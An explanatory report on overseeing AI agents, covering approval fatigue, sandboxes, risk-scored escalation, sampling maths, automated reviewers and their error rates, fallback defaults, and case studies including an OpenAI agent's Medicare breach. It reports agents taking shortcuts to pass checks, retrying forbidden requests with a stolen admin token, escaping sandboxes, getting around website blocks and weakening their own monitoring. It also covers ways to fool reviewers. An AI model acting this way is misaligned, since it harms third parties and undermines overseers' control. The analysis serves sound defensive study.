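Tools that learn from their users can make such lapses permanent. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. For example, someone might approve 30 similar requests at the end of a long day because they are tired, and the tool could then treat those approvals as standing permission and stop asking.

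Better permission prompts would still miss some failures, because not every failure involves an action that a person should have refused. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. The agent used only one fly. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

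The researchers found the shortcut only when they reconstructed what the agent had done. Such reconstruction can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe another case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Passi and Singh argue that developers often add confirmation prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. In the fruit fly task, every command could have been harmless, and someone approving the commands one at a time would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

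## Choosing which actions a person reviews

If people approve dangerous requests partly because they get so many harmless ones, one remedy is to ask them less often. Someone then has to decide which actions a person should review. In the earlier example, 40 AI agents take 1,000 actions an hour, and a careful reviewer has time to check only 20.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. Reviewing a harmless action, even correctly, uses up attention that a dangerous action may need later. A company can conserve attention by setting fixed limits on what agents may do, using an automated reviewer, or sending people only the riskiest actions or a random sample. Most real systems combine several of these methods.

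### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is a rule that a program enforces without judging the particular case. The program compares each proposed action with the rule, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. For example, a rule might block any command that deletes a folder and its contents. A sandbox is a broader limit, a closed-off environment where an agent can work freely but can't reach other files or the internet.

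Fixed limits on what an agent can do can save reviewers a lot of attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, so only the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

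An agent can ignore a written instruction, so instructions alone don't set fixed limits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, some of them behind a program that enforced the rules. The program refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, an agent sent a forbidden request seven times and tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The program refused every attempt. When agents had a neutral instruction file and no such program, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

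Fixed limits miss harm that depends on content or circumstances. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in permission controls. Those controls could enforce at most about 17% of the rules. A permission rule can block a particular command, file path or web address, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect the files' contents. A sandbox also doesn't prevent damage inside it, such as an agent overwriting a day's work.

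Strict limits can also lead people to remove them. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write very broad exceptions. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, which turns off the protections.

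### Escalating the riskiest actions

A program can choose which actions a person reviews by giving each one a risk score and escalating those above a threshold. The rest go ahead without review, including any dangerous action with a low score.

The threshold also determines how much of the reviewer's time goes to false alarms. A program with the same error rates as the 50 reviewers in the earlier example would escalate about 52 of the company's 1,000 hourly actions. Nearly all of those would be harmless, and the reviewer has time for only 20. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but some harmful actions would probably no longer reach the reviewer.

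Researchers have worked on this choice since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow studied when a classifier should decline to answer because it is too unsure. Later work on "learning to defer" also considers how good the person is. In its simplest form, the system passes a case to a person when:

P(person is right) > P(machine is right)

A machine that is only 60% sure should therefore keep a case if the person would be right only half the time.

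This rule ignores workload, so if one expert were better than the machine and all their colleagues at everything, the system would send that expert every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called DeCCaF, which limits how many cases each person gets and takes into account that some errors cost more than others. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

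DeCCaF still assumes that an analyst is as reliable on the last alert of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that models a person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling as cases accumulate. Because FALCON tracks how many cases the person has already had, it may decide a hard case itself late in a session when it would have passed the same case to the person earlier. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets, but the experts were again simulated.

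### When more reviews let more danger through

Turan combines these ideas in a model of a person overseeing a coding agent. Turan labelled the 125 actions in the test set by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. The model classes the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. A program scores every action from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach the threshold.

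The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls to 80% after 35 reviews, 50% after 50, and 20% from 65 onwards.

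| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends the reviewer 80 actions instead of 125 and lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions instead of 47. Escalating a dangerous action gives the reviewer at least a 20% chance of catching it, whereas without review it would certainly run. But each extra review can also make the reviewer less reliable on later actions. Beyond a certain point, most of the added actions are harmless, and the drop in reliability lets through more dangerous actions than the extra reviews catch.

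This is a simulation on 125 actions with an assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewers took part. Turan says the result follows from the assumed curve and would need to be confirmed in a study of real people.

The high percentages also depend on the unusual test set, in which two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. Even a perfect program that escalated only the 83 dangerous actions would overload a reviewer with a capacity of 25, who would let 37% of them through by the same formula. If only two actions in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect program would send the reviewer two an hour. In practice, most of the load would come from false alarms, so a better risk score could help more than the ideal threshold.

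Real reviewers may also start out catching far fewer than 100% of dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending them fewer requests would not have made them reliable.

Reviewers may not agree on what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. A threshold therefore partly reflects how much risk a company will accept, which better scoring can't settle.

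An attacker could also tire a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the program escalates 88% of the harmless actions, a stream of 50 gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the chance rises above zero. This assumes that the program still escalates the malicious action, which becomes less certain as the threshold for escalation rises.

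### Random samples

A company can also have people review actions picked at random. This requires only a complete record of what the agents did, and it gives an estimate of how often something goes wrong. Nobody has to know in advance what a dangerous action looks like, so a random sample can reveal problems that the rules and risk scores were not designed to catch.

If a given share of actions is harmful (the rate), the chance that one randomly chosen action is harmless is 1 − rate. The chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − rate)ⁿ. For 95% confidence of finding at least one harmful action, that chance must be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives the number of reviews:

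n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995 reviews. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 150 hours.

That figure assumes reviewers never miss a harmful action they are shown. If they caught only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would recognise one harmful action in about every 7,350 actions they reviewed. They would need about 22,000 reviews, which would take 1,100 hours.

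Reviewers who find no harmful actions in a sample may have missed some. After 2,995 clean reviews, a company could be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, but only if its reviewers would have noticed any harmful action in the sample. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, the same result would be compatible with a rate of about seven in 1,000. The company therefore needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, which it can measure by planting known errors.

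The formula also assumes that harmful actions are spread independently through the record. If one faulty agent does all the damage in a single night, reviewing thousands of actions from other nights won't reveal it.

Random sampling stops few harmful actions, because most of them never reach the reviewer and the rest have often already run. It is mainly useful for checking the other methods, by sampling the actions they let through. If the company's reviewer spent five of their 20 reviews an hour on this, they would complete 200 in a 40-hour week and need 15 weeks to reach 2,995.

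### Automated review before human review

An automated reviewer reads a proposed action and some of its context, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Unlike a simple list of rules, it can take into account what the user asked for.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and undo those changes later. A separate model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

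Anthropic shows the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An agent's explanation might persuade the reviewer to approve an action by claiming that the user had already agreed to it, and tool results could include instructions planted in a web page or file. But this means the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned it, the agent may have looked up the name or made it up.

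In Anthropic's test of unauthorised actions, the reviewer did worse when it saw the explanations and tool results as well as the commands. It missed the fewest unauthorised actions when it saw only the commands, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that an agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped reviewers catch problems that the actions alone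 did not reveal, so removing it from the review isn't always right.

The reviewer in auto mode is a model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags an action, it goes over the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published the error rates in March 2026.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
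|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage reconsiders only the actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it roughly triples the misses in the synthetic test and raises them by more than two and a half times in the real cases.

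If all of the company's 1,000 hourly actions went to this reviewer, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 85. Both stages together would wrongly block about four and stop, on average, 1.7 of the two harmful actions. About three in ten blocks would be justified, compared with one in 29 for the 50 human reviewers in the earlier example.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

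When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reserves the person's attention for sessions where something keeps going wrong, but they never see actions that the reviewer wrongly allows.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, keeps Codex in the same sandbox and changes only who approves requests to go outside it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720.

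Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users approve, but it is weaker evidence that its decisions are right, because users may have approved some requests without reading them. They warn that the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

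### What later tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, was the first independent test of auto mode. The tasks made the user's goal clear but not its limits, such as exactly which files to remove. In the test, 81% of the dangerous actions went ahead, partly because the reviewer never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When an agent could not delete something with a command, it sometimes got the same result by editing a file.

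Even among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their own tasks were deliberately ambiguous. An automated reviewer therefore has no single error rate that applies to every company's work. A team that often gives vague instructions should expect more misses than one that specifies what agents may access or change.

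Anthropic's August post reports better results than its earlier ones. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then strengthened the reviewer, partly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether its code is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

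In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its newest models without a reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

These tests count how many attacks a reviewer stops, which can make a bad reviewer look good. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers the same action with and without valid permission. For instance, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks will get half of these cases wrong.

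In one run, a small model blocked all 80 forbidden actions but let through only ten of 80 permitted ones. It had often failed to produce an answer in the required format, and the system treated every such failure as a block. After Jing and colleagues forced it to use the right format, it still blocked all 80 forbidden actions and let through 71 of the permitted ones.

Adding another automated reviewer doesn't necessarily help. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control rules, the best model wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model to agree prevented that error but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed. Jing and colleagues point out that users may respond to repeated false alarms by turning the reviewer off or giving the agent broader permissions.

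### Who reviews the reviewer?

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). People still disagree about whether handing routine approvals to machines solves the problem or only moves it to another system that humans have to oversee.

The main argument for handing reviews over to AI is that people can't keep up. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was one of three auditors who investigated a major incident involving AI agents. In Inc. Russia, he says that the volume of data made it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI.

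Supporters also compare automated review with how people review in practice rather than with careful human review. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi concedes that auto mode is not entirely safe but notes that many people had been clicking "yes" mostly without thinking. Anthropic's planted-command experiment supports this argument.

Critics worry that the agent and its reviewer could fail together. The programmer Simon Willison told Inc. Russia that a malicious model might suspect that another model is watching it and try to deceive that model. He prefers detailed logs of network activity and conventional tools for analysing them. Exame reports a warning from AISI that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that frontier models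 are becoming harder to monitor.

An automated reviewer also needs people to maintain it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI of what AI companies have published about their internal safeguards. When a company introduces a new model, its monitor may keep using rules based on the previous model's behaviour until someone updates them. Staff may also delete rules that have never flagged anything. This saves effort, but a rule against something that happens once in 100,000 actions can be necessary even if it flags nothing for a long time.

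The same analysis shows that people may see little of this work. When Anthropic monitors its own coding agents, people read roughly 30 summaries a week, after the sessions have ended. If those summaries were chosen at random, it would take almost two years to build up a random sample of 2,995.

People still have to oversee the automated reviewer, as critics rightly point out, but this can be easier than approving every action. A company can test the reviewer on thousands of recorded actions, change its instructions and test it on the same actions again. A person tested this way would get tired and remember the answers. However, a flaw in an automated reviewer affects every agent that relies on it, and an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly.

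Checking the reviewer's approvals by hand also becomes less useful as the reviewer improves. If two actions in 1,000 are harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of them, only about one approved action in 2,900 is harmful. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people who never miss a harmful action would need to check nearly 8,800 approvals, and people who catch 13.6% of harmful actions would need to check about 64,000. People are also especially likely to overlook very rare problems. Deliberate attacks like Apollo's find a good reviewer's weaknesses much faster, but they reveal only the kinds of failure that the testers think to try.

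Companies can also let a machine handle routine approvals while reserving some decisions for people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright and let auto mode judge other actions. One engineer has Claude Code review colleagues' code, but switches back to interactive mode for this task and checks each review before it goes out.

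## What a system does when nobody responds

Automated reviewers and risk scores pass some actions to a person, but that person may be asleep, in a meeting or busy with an earlier request. Until someone answers, the system can proceed with the action, wait, or stop in a safe state, which is a condition it can enter and hold without human help or further harm. If the designers didn't consider what should happen when nobody answers, the system will still do one of these things, but perhaps not the one they would have chosen.

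### Proceed, wait or stop

When nobody responds, a system can reasonably proceed with an action that is easy to reverse. An agent drafting a report can ask whether to use British or American spelling, pick one if it gets no reply, and let the user change it later. Waiting is better when an action is hard to undo and not urgent, such as a first payment to a new supplier. Stopping is better for machines that are dangerous while they run, such as a factory robot whose sensors no longer show where the workers are.

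One agent may need different defaults for different actions. Waiting is better than proceeding if:

chance the action is harmful × loss if it is > cost of waiting

Suppose an accounting agent flags a $50,000 invoice at 2 a.m. that has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Paying it would lose $2,500 on average, while waiting until 9 a.m. might cost a $100 late fee, so the agent should wait. Suppose the same agent then finds customer records leaking from a server and asks for permission to disconnect it. Disconnecting it needlessly would take a website offline overnight, but seven more hours of leaking could expose thousands of people. The better default in this case is to disconnect the server, provided the company has authorized the agent to do so in advance.

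Stopping can do harm. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a hospital ventilator that switched off because nobody answered its alarm could kill the patient. The safe response is for the ventilator to keep running on its last settings and sound a louder alarm. A car can stop, but may do so in a bad place. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's robotaxis added to the congestion when they stopped to wait for human confirmation.

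A software agent can cause harm by stopping partway through a task, just as a car can by stopping in a junction. If it stops while moving customer records between two databases, it may leave some customers in both and others in neither. Programmers can avoid this by making the move all-or-nothing, so that an interruption leaves the old database intact. Some pauses are also safe only for a while. For example, pausing payroll on Friday evening does no harm until salaries are due on Monday.

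### Enough time to intervene

If the system carries on while a person decides, the person can prevent the harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

All of these times start when the harmful activity begins. The time to harm ends when the damage has happened and nobody can reverse it. Time an alert spends in a queue counts as time to notice.

In the earlier example, 40 agents take 1,000 actions an hour, and a request waits an average of 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If only the agent that made the request stops, the others take about 200 actions before the reviewer opens it and about 50 more during a three-minute review. That may not matter if the problem is confined to one agent, but if all 40 are working from the same faulty instruction, stopping one prevents only a fortieth of the damage.

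OpenAI has published some figures on how quickly its monitoring can detect an escape. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it expanded its monitoring and tested the expanded monitor on a simulation of the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitor could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. In September, when a model in a supposedly isolated environment found a way onto the live internet, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

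OpenAI believes the earlier warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents, and thirty hours is long enough to read an alert and shut down a test. But staff investigated an alert in June and let the evaluation continue, so the earlier warning would have helped only if they had also understood it better.

A monitor that checks at intervals can also miss fast damage. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer examines OpenAI's most sensitive training runs and its internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. If checks were 30 minutes apart and trouble was equally likely to start at any moment, the next check would come 15 minutes later on average. An agent that needed ten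 minutes to do damage would finish before the next check two-thirds of the time.

### Timeouts, switches and limits

Designers can meet the time condition by slowing the harm down, or by having a machine respond so that nobody has to.

A timeout sets how long the system waits for an answer before it falls back on its default. Its length matters a great deal when the reviewer has a queue. In the standard queueing model used earlier, with 16 requests an hour and a mean wait of 12 minutes, 57% of requests wait longer than five minutes, 11% longer than half an hour and 1.5% longer than an hour, assuming that requests keep their place in the queue after they time out. With a five-minute timeout and a default of "proceed", more than half of the actions would go ahead before the reviewer had looked at them. A default of "refuse" would instead block more than half of the requests, including harmless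 ones.

A dead-man's switch requires a person to keep signalling that they are there. A train driver holds down a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. A company could similarly authorise an agent for an hour at a time, so that it stops unless someone renews the authorisation. The switch detects absence but not inattention. Some drivers have weighed the pedal down, and someone who renews an agent's authorisation by habit knows no more about what it is doing than someone who approves its commands by habit.

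A watchdog timer checks the machine instead of the person. The program has to reset a countdown regularly, for example every few seconds. If the program freezes, the countdown runs out and a separate circuit restarts the program or puts the equipment in a safe state. This catches software that has stalled, but not software that is still running and doing the wrong thing.

Spending and rate limits cap the damage while nobody is watching:

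largest loss before someone responds = limit per hour × hours until they respond

If an agent can pay out at most $2,000 an hour and the accountant is away from 2 a.m. to 9 a.m., it can lose no more than $14,000 in that time. But the limit has to cover the whole fleet, because forty agents with separate limits of $2,000 an hour could pay out $80,000 an hour without any of them exceeding its limit.

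Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, and it stops for the rest of the day when the index falls 20%. The shorter halts end automatically, so they only give people time to work out what is happening. A company could similarly pause its agents for 15 minutes after a sudden jump in deleted files, but if it had nobody to investigate, the pause would only postpone the deletions.

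Making an action reversible extends the time to harm. An email program can hold each message for a minute before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days. This period has to be longer than the overseer's longest likely absence. A 24-hour undo window is long enough on a Tuesday, but if an agent deletes the wrong folder on a Friday night, the window closes before staff return on Monday.

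Automated cars combine several of these methods. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, a car nearing the limits of what it can handle first signals the driver to take over. It keeps driving while its warnings intensify. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous, but less so than continuing to move with nobody in control.

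### Ending an unattended run

Claude Code's auto mode normally calls in a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. When a programmer runs Claude Code from a script, it can't ask anyone, so it ends the run when it reaches either limit.

False alarms will rarely trigger the first limit. The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so three mistakes in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident, because an agent that did nothing wrong would get there after about 5,000 reviewed actions. This could end a very long job needlessly.

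The rule also counts only the attempts that the reviewer blocks. At the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions, an agent that made three independent harmful attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Ending the run can stop an agent that keeps trying after it is blocked, but it offers little protection against one that succeeds on the first try.

Anthropic chose a less strict default for work that one agent hands to another. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer checks everything it did. If something seems wrong, the first agent still gets the results, along with a security warning. This keeps a false alarm from wasting a long piece of work, but nobody has to read the warning before the first agent continues.

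### Knight Capital: staff at their desks

On August 1, 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US share trading, led to losses of more than $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described the error in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The eighth server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Programmers had since moved the function that told the program when an order was complete, without retesting the program. The new code reused a setting that switched on the old program. For each customer order it received, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the market even after it had bought or sold enough.

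| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system sends the first of 97 emails naming the error |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see unusually large positions building up |
| After 9:30 | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers start to fail as well |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The emails gave staff 89 minutes' warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

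Staff noticed the growing positions quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand them. The account where the trades accumulated also held positions from other sources, which made the cause hard to trace. The monitoring tool did not show the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by almost $150 million a minute and passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have reacted in that time, but software could have blocked further orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also capped the price of individual orders, but this did not help because the main problem was the number of orders.

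The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A clear rule shortens the response, because staff can disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterwards. Knight lost about $10 million on average for each minute its staff spent on diagnosis. Disconnecting would also have harmed customers who were relying on Knight to trade, but the harm would have been much smaller.

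Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The order also describes an earlier warning in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

### Patriot: a minute to decide

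Knight could have stopped trading at little risk, but the crew of a missile battery may have to decide quickly because waiting could kill them. Early on March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not reply to the system's identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the misclassification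 and the aircraft's destruction.

The crew had a minute, which was enough time to press a button, but they had few ways to check the computer's answer. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had not loaded one of the two identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, not on recognising false alarms.

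The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. With a real missile, the same delay could have killed the crew, so a rule to wait when in doubt would not have solved the problem. The inquiry put more weight on what happened before that minute. It found, for example, that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

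The Patriot missile defence system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to the US defence think tank CNAS (2017). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. MIT Technology Review reports that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found Patriot's operating protocol in the Iraq war was "largely automatic".

Two days after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, a Patriot battery mistakenly locked on to a US F-16, as SpaceNews reports, and on April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Under the ban, a Patriot would not fire if its crew did nothing. That would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because according to the British summary, the crew launched that missile themselves.

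The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war (two of about 11), according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of how much the crews relied on the computer's classification.

### The Medicare breach: nobody watching

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then gained access to the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

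| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in the site | 88 |
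| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |

Nobody was in a position to stop the agent. The site refused some of its requests, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around these blocks. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government would investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

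Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the site had a weakness that let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. Anyone else who found this weakness might have been able to use it during the 83 days before OpenAI's email, when Services Australia had no warning that it needed fixing.

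OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 54 days, or at least had no record of it. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then took another 29 days to send the email, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is reasonable for a company to check the facts before reporting a break-in by its own system, but the agency needed much less certainty to begin its own checks and could have started them the same day.

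The email then went to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It sat unread for almost 36 hours. Organisations, like machines, need a rule for what to do when nobody responds. If OpenAI had required an acknowledgement within, say, an hour, and a phone call to someone senior if none came, it would have saved most of that time.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and the company's handling of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. That should shorten the 29 days, but shortening the first 54 depends on monitoring agents while they run.

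### Keeping the controls out of reach

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, which is useful only if it still works when the system misbehaves. This is why a watchdog timer usually runs on its own circuit, where a fault in the program can't switch it off. Knight's monitoring tool had a milder form of this problem, since the surge of trades it was supposed to reveal also slowed it down.

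An AI agent can interfere with its controls without planning to escape them. An agent told to tidy up a project's code may alter its monitor if it has permission to edit the project's settings and those settings include the monitor. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during routine coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

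One protection is to forbid such changes. By default, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocks attempts to disable logging or alter the agent's own permissions. But that reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, so a stronger protection is to give the agent no access to the controls. The monitor can run under a separate account, keep its logs where the agent can't change them, and send its alerts through a channel that the agent can't silence. The stop control can cut the agent's network connection or cancel its passwords from outside, whether or not the agent cooperates.

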